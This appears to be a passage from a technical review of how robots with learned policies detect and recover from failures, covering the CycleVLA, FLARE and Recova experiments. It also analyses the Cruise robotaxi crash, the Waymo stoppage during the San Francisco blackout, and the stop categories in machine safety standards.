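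Two other versions of the system were used to test the alarm and the choice of retreat destination separately. One replaced the TIDE alarm with FAIL-Detect but kept the same checkpoints, and the robot still succeeded in 67.5% of the disturbed attempts. The other kept TIDE but ended the retreat as soon as the alarm cleared, and the robot succeeded in only 20.8%, about the same as with no recovery. Ending the retreat that early leaves the robot on the path that led it into trouble. Deleting too few tokens causes a similar problem in text generation.

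### Going back by subtask

In *CycleVLA*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) divide a task into subtasks and check for signs of failure near the end of each, where they say many failures occur. For example, a peg that is about to jam is already visibly misaligned.

This requires retraining the policy. A language model splits each demonstration into subtasks such as moving to an object or closing the gripper. The policy then learns to output two extra numbers with every action, one for its progress through the current subtask and one for whether the subtask is over.

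When progress reaches 0.9, the system sends images from two cameras to GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, which decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it chooses the earliest subtask that would restore whatever is missing. For example, if an object has fallen on the way to a plate, the robot must return to the grasp. The arm replays its recorded joint positions in reverse and tries again from there, up to three times per subtask. The objects stay where they are, as in the system by Landeg and Tambe.

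For the first chunk of the new attempt, the policy draws eight samples and the system chooses the one closest on average to the others:

chosen chunk = the aᵢ with the smallest average distance d(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all samples aⱼ

The method, known as minimum Bayes risk decoding, comes from language models and needs no trained checker. It always returns one of the samples, so it avoids averaging two safe paths into an unsafe one. But if most of the samples reach for the wrong object, the chosen one will too.

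Ma and colleagues tested this on a physical arm that hung a teapot on a peg, sorted fruit onto plates, and put a can and a milk carton into cookware. Each task had 15 attempts per condition. The average success rate rose from 80% (36 of 45 attempts) to 91% (41 of 45). The five extra successes could easily be due to chance.

In a harder test, a person deliberately caused an error in every attempt. They put a similar-looking object near the target, moved the target's destination, or moved the target elsewhere and put a different object in its place. In one case, the person replaced a grape with an eggplant just as the gripper was about to close. The robot completed about 80% of these attempts.

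The 80% is hard to interpret for two reasons. The person introduced each error shortly before the scheduled check, because the policy could often cope with earlier changes on its own. The test therefore shows how the check performs when it comes at the right moment. Ma and colleagues also report no trials of the policy without correction on these errors, and some of them, especially a distracting object nearby, might not have caused it to fail.

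### Separating the retreat from the retraining

The physical comparison used the same retrained policy with and without correction, so retraining can't explain its gain. Simulation results on LIBERO show what each part contributed for a different policy, a variant of OpenVLA-OFT:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no correction | 90.8% |
| Subtask training, no correction | 89.3% |
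| Subtask training, going back, random choice among samples | 92.5% |
| Subtask training, going back, consensus choice | 95.3% |
| Subtask training, consensus choice throughout, no decision about going back | 96.9% |

Retraining on subtasks didn't help by itself. Going back added 3.2 percentage points, and choosing the retry by consensus added another 2.8. The best version applied the consensus choice from the start and at every transition between subtasks, without using GPT-5.2 to decide whether to go back. It took about 2.2 times as much computing time as the full system. Choosing movements more carefully may therefore work at least as well as going back after a mistake, and it would be much more useful when going back can't undo the mistake, such as when a robot spills a full glass.

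For π0.5, CycleVLA's gain on LIBERO-Plus was far larger, from 65.0% to 86.0%, but this comparison mixes the effects of retraining and recovery. One of the two biggest improvements, from 65.7% to 96.7%, came on instructions with altered wording. A language model that breaks an unusual instruction into simple steps would probably help with such instructions even if the robot never moved backwards.

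Some decisions to go back were also false alarms. When Ma and colleagues ended every attempt as soon as GPT-5.2 predicted a failure, the success rate fell from 89.3% to 79.7%, so the model must have flagged roughly one in nine of the attempts that would have succeeded. In these tasks a needless retreat only takes time, but they acknowledge that their method assumes reversible movements. The calls to GPT-5.2 also took 13 to 15 seconds per simulated attempt, a delay that matters more when an object is moving, such as a rolling glass, than when it is at rest.

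### Retrying the movement or resetting the object

If a cup has fallen over, moving the arm back still leaves the policy with a scene it never learned to handle. In *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the robot therefore retries when the objects are still in a normal state and only the arm is out of place. When an object has toppled or got stuck, the robot first resets it with a separate skill.

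Zhao and colleagues argue that policies are bad at retrying because of how people demonstrate tasks. In the recordings, a hand above the plate is always holding something, so the policy can learn to track its progress by the arm's position and continue the task even when a grasp has failed.

To break this link, their software adds random arm movements between the steps of a demonstration, shifting the arm by up to half a metre and turning it by up to 45 degrees. It then adds a movement back to where the next step begins. The policy learns only from the movement back and the step that follows, so it practises continuing from unusual positions without learning the random movements.

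For resets, Gemini 2.5 Pro analyzes videos of failures and identifies the object the robot must deal with first, such as the closed lid when a coffee pod has jammed under it. People then demonstrate each reset 20 times, and software expands these demonstrations to 500 examples. Each reset skill is a small add-on to the same policy. When a monitoring model detects a toppled cup, it switches the robot to the "reset the cup" skill and later back to the task.

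On a physical arm, successes rose from 25 to 30 out of 40 when stacking three blocks, and from 18 to 22 out of 40 when inserting a U-shaped block. Both increases could be due to chance, and these trials don't separate the effect of retries from that of resets. The contributions are clearer in four simulated tasks, where π0.5 succeeded 60.5% of the time on average, 70.0% after the retry training and 73.5% with reset skills as well. When a person chose which reset to use, success rose to 80.5%, so the monitor's decisions were limiting the success rate.

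Some of the resets were also unreliable. In separate simulated tests, the robot reset a coffee machine's lid 84% of the time and a T-shaped block 88% of the time, but a coffee pod only 24% of the time and the U-shaped block only 20%. Righting a toppled pod means grasping it, turning it and setting it upright, which can be harder than the original task. A failed attempt could leave the object in a worse position than before.

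The supplement to *FLARE* explicitly excludes situations from which the robot can't recover. Its examples are an object that has fallen on the floor and a toppled coffee machine that is too big for the gripper.

### A growing store of recovery skills

FLARE's set of resets stays fixed once training ends. *ReCoVLA* (2026) has a similar limit. It trains corrective policies in simulation, one for each category of failure, and uses them on a physical Fetch robot when a vision-language model recognises the category. For any other failure, the robot has to rely on its original policy.

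In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let the collection of recovery skills grow. They begin in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workstation, because exploring failures on real hardware requires frequent resets and can damage objects. An AI agent that writes code builds the copy, attempts the task and develops a recovery skill whenever it fails. It produced 25 such skills for four tasks, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg. Successful recoveries in simulation also become training examples for a recovery policy, separate from the policy that does the task.

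On the physical robots, a vision-language model compares the scene with how it looked at the start. If something needs repair, the model selects a recovery instruction, and the recovery policy has up to 50 seconds to carry it out. The model then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. The system aims for a state equivalent to the starting one, so objects don't have to return to their exact positions. If the recovery fails or nobody has trained a recovery for the problem, a person demonstrates one, and the demonstration becomes training data for a new skill.

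Liu and colleagues tested the result on four tasks, with 20 attempts each: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing mahjong tiles, and discarding them. The original policies succeeded in 23.8% of attempts. Further training on successful attempts and human demonstrations from the robots' own work raised this to 77.5%, and switching on the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. The extra training added 43 successes out of 80 attempts, a clear improvement. The recovery skills added another 8, which could be partly or wholly due to chance, although success rose on all four tasks.

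People also took over from the system less often over time on the one task where Liu and colleagues tracked this. They took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth and last round. With only seven episodes, the true takeover rate in the last round could still be as high as about 35%. The count also leaves out episodes that the operator discarded.

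Recova checks for problems only every ten seconds, and the model typically takes another 4.5 seconds to respond while the task policy keeps moving the robot. This is fast enough for a fallen mahjong tile, which stays in place until the robot picks it up. It is too slow for a knocked-over glass of water, because most of the water would spill before the system checked the scene.

### What the robots could break

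The blocks, tiles, rings, towels and cans in these trials can fall a short distance and still be usable, so a robot can use the same objects in a second attempt. People reset the scene between attempts, and during Recova's data collection they could also pause a run to adjust it by hand. The results therefore barely reflect the time and material that a mistake would waste in a home.

As in simulation, the scores also don't show drops that the robot later corrects. Liu and colleagues have somewhat stricter rules for mahjong tiles. When the robot draws a tile, no tile may be lying fallen at the end, and the rest of the wall must be unchanged. But a trial would still pass if the robot knocked a tile over and stood it up again. In their physical trials of SafeLoop, however, Lou and colleagues counted hazards directly.

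None of these recovery trials involved liquids. Wang and colleagues' robot carried and poured water, but that experiment tested a checker, not recovery. The closest thing to a fragile object was probably the teapot in Ma and colleagues' experiment. They report the share of attempts in which the robot hung it up, but not how often the teapot fell.

People came close to the robots, since somebody had to nudge the objects and swap the fruit. One of Rewind-IL's disturbed tasks involved a knife. The published results record only whether the robot finished its task, not how near the arms came to a person's hand or how fast they retreated. Both would be worth measuring, because a rewind can be a sudden movement in an unexpected direction.

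Researchers could measure irreversible losses without breaking anything by putting water in a plastic cup and weighing the cup before and after each attempt. The difference in weight would be the amount the robot spilled, even when the cup ended up standing in the right place.

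## Evidence from deployed robots and vehicles

Researchers can choose objects that survive a fall, but companies can't choose what their machines hit on public streets. The most detailed public records of fallbacks going wrong concern robotaxis (driverless taxis). In one case, a car moved when it should have stayed still, and in another, many stationary cars blocked traffic.

### The Cruise crash

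Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, operated robotaxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of the analysis with a California regulator. The times below are Exponent's, except for the connection to remote staff, which comes from Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*:

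| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at about 30 km/h, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, to pull over |
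| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a second stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car's software detected an unidentified object ahead and braked, which was a sensible first response but came late. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided contact, but that a human driver would probably have reacted too late.

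The software then selected a response to the collision based partly on the location of the impact, which it took from tracking data recorded just before contact. Only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the relevant laser sensors, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For a side impact, the software selected the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

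The car was already in that lane, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place and the car kept driving.

The error that affected the software's response was about the pedestrian's position. Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed the response, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible pedestrian.

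### A recovery based on the same mistake

Pulling over was meant to make the situation safer, but the software chose this action using the same faulty tracking that had lost the pedestrian. The errors of the driving system and its fallback were therefore not independent. Similarly, if a sensor can't detect clear glass, using it to check a robot's action twice will miss the glass both times.

The dragging ended after the wheel sensors showed one wheel turning differently from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and never identified a trapped person. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. But the warning came four seconds after the car had started moving again, so it limited the harm without preventing it.

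Some laboratory robots recover by retracing their path, but reversing the Cruise car would have dragged the pedestrian a second time. When emergency crews arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was.

Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote help before it moves. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected about three seconds after the car first stopped, when it was already pulling over. One of them had seen the pedestrian land on the hood, so a short wait might have prevented the dragging. This is uncertain because the remote team also described the crash to Cruise as a minor collision.

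A simple calculation shows why waiting makes sense. Let p be the probability that somebody is under the car, H the harm of driving on in that case, and D the harm of blocking the lane. Moving is better only if:

pH < D

If H is 10,000 times as large as D, the car should stay still even when p is only 0.1%. Cruise's software had just detected a collision with a possible pedestrian and had lost track of her, so it had little basis for assuming p was close to zero.

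Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 950 copies of its driving software. According to Cruise, its cars pulled over after many collisions and stayed still after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise states that with the update, the car would have remained stationary in the 2 October collision. The update corrects the response to one kind of collision, but the software must still choose between moving and staying still after others.

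The published figures are not enough to judge whether pulling over was a good rule overall. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, but that count does not measure how often pulling over prevented a second crash.

Cruise also controlled much of the evidence. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise showed journalists a video that left out the dragging, and its first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention it. The law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and found no proof that staff meant to mislead the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

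### When stopping caused the trouble

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had many robotaxis on the streets.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

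In a later filing with the California regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, though not all were at dark traffic lights. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage.

SFCTA also describes the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is the number of stops, not cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

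The cars could easily start driving again after they stopped, but some of the delays they caused had consequences that nobody could undo. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

### A fallback that many machines share

Asking for help works well when one car needs it. It can fail when hundreds of cars need it for the same reason.

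Suppose 20 remote assistants are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an assistant. This delay builds up even though the assistants work as fast as before and each car still follows a rule that is sensible on its own.

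Waymo told city officials it has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars. Its phone line for emergency crews became overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The harm of standing still, D in the earlier formula, therefore depends on what other machines are doing. One stationary car may block a lane for a few minutes, but hundreds can help stop traffic across a district. A rule to wait for a person might have spared the pedestrian in the Cruise crash, but a similar rule made the Waymo stoppage worse. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly.

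Waymo's product director has since said at a public hearing that the company can now send instructions to its whole fleet during an outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to request help, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions, and a mistaken instruction could affect every car at once.

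The harm caused by the stopped cars is hard to measure. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the dark traffic lights, which also delayed human drivers. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, acknowledges that the city's records can't fully show the effect on emergency services. At a regulator's conference in January 2026, a Waymo representative mentioned only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company initially withheld its count of stops as a trade secret.

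The problem extends beyond one power cut. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reported that in July 2026 NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from the cars' makers.

### Stops in the safety standards

Engineers who write safety standards have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They have different effects on a robot arm that is carrying a full glass:

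| Category | What happens to motor power | Likely effect on the glass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | The brakes stop the arm abruptly and the water spills. A gripper that needs power to hold on drops the glass |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arm can slow down smoothly, but the gripper may let go afterwards |
| 2 | It stays on after the machine has stopped | The arm can stop smoothly and keep hold of the glass, but a control fault could make it move again |

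An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. These categories protect people from a machine that might start moving again, which is the main danger from a saw or a press. They offer less protection when the danger comes from what the machine is holding. If an arm has pinned somebody against a wall, cutting the power may lock the brakes and keep the person trapped.

Industrial robots have a protective stop. The 2011 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-1 defines this as an interruption that stops motion for safety and keeps the program's place so work can resume. A laser scanner might trigger one when somebody walks too close. ISO (2025) published a revised edition in February 2025.

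A protective stop is the closest industrial equivalent to pausing a robot policy after a checker flags an action. A conventional factory robot can resume more easily because it continues a fixed program among objects in known positions. A robot that uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model must take in a new observation and generate a new movement, and may make the same mistake again.

For automated vehicles, the corresponding term is "minimal risk condition", from SAE J3016, which defines terms for driving automation. Koopman explains that it means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level. SAE J3016 also states that it does not attempt to define safety. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while moving to reach a minimal risk condition.

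Cruise ranked its cars' malfunctions in five levels so that a car with less remaining ability would attempt a simpler fallback. At the first two levels, a car could keep driving, with restrictions if necessary. At the third, it pulled over. At the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections, and at the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

This ranking works for broken parts, but Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the Cruise crash, and the car was not at any of the five levels before it. The car was fully able to drive to the side of the road, but its software had the wrong information about what was underneath it.

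### Robots that fall without power

A two-legged humanoid robot falls over when the power goes off because its motors must constantly correct its balance, whereas a factory arm bolted to the floor stays upright.

Treat the robot as a stiff pole with its weight concentrated at height h. If nothing corrects a small lean θ₀, it grows roughly as:

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t · √(g/h))

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a lean of one degree grows to ten degrees in about 0.9 seconds. A robot whose knees go slack may collapse sooner. Anyone nearby has little time to move away, and whatever the robot is carrying falls with it.

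A safer fallback might be for the robot to put down its load and then kneel or sit, keeping the power on until it is stable. This takes time and a clear patch of floor, and the robot must still be able to balance. If its cameras have missed a child behind it, sitting down could hurt the child, and a system that relies on the same cameras will give no warning. Cruise's error was also a recovery movement based on a false picture of the surroundings.

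Holding on can be dangerous too. A robot lifting a heavy box above a person should neither drop it nor hold it until the battery runs out. The right fallback depends on the load, the people nearby and how long the robot can hold its position.

Existing standards do not deal well with actively balanced robots. IEEE (2025) notes that most were written for robots that are fixed in place or stable without active balancing. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balanced robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

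A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill part of this gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies comment on. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean completion in about mid-2028.

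Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover household robots or loads that can be dangerous by their nature, such as molten metal.

### Robots run by learned policies

Nobody seems to have published an investigation like Exponent's for a robot that runs on a VLA. Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence, Figure and 1X all develop robots with learned policies, but none appears to have published a detailed account of how often a checker flags its robots' actions in everyday use, or what the robots do next.

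A robot recovering from an unsafe output might stop with its motors on, put down what it is holding or hand control to a remote operator. Outsiders can't compare how well these fallbacks work without a record of when each company uses them and what happens next. The lack of published incidents doesn't show that accidents are rare. Cruise and Waymo revealed much of what is known about their failures only under pressure from regulators.

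The robotaxi cases are an imperfect substitute because their software works differently. Cruise's system had separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a route, along with explicit rules for responding to a collision. Exponent could therefore trace the dragging to a wrong impact location and a wrong map label. A VLA has no such separate steps, so an investigator may not be able to identify a single stored value as the mistake.

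The comparison is closer for the software around a VLA. In SafeLoop and CycleVLA, the policy's actions and the decision to retreat both depend on camera images, so the policy and the recovery software can miss the same object. Cruise's crash shows how missing an object can turn a recovery into a second accident. It can't show how often this would happen with robot arms, which move at different speeds, around different objects and usually within reach of people.
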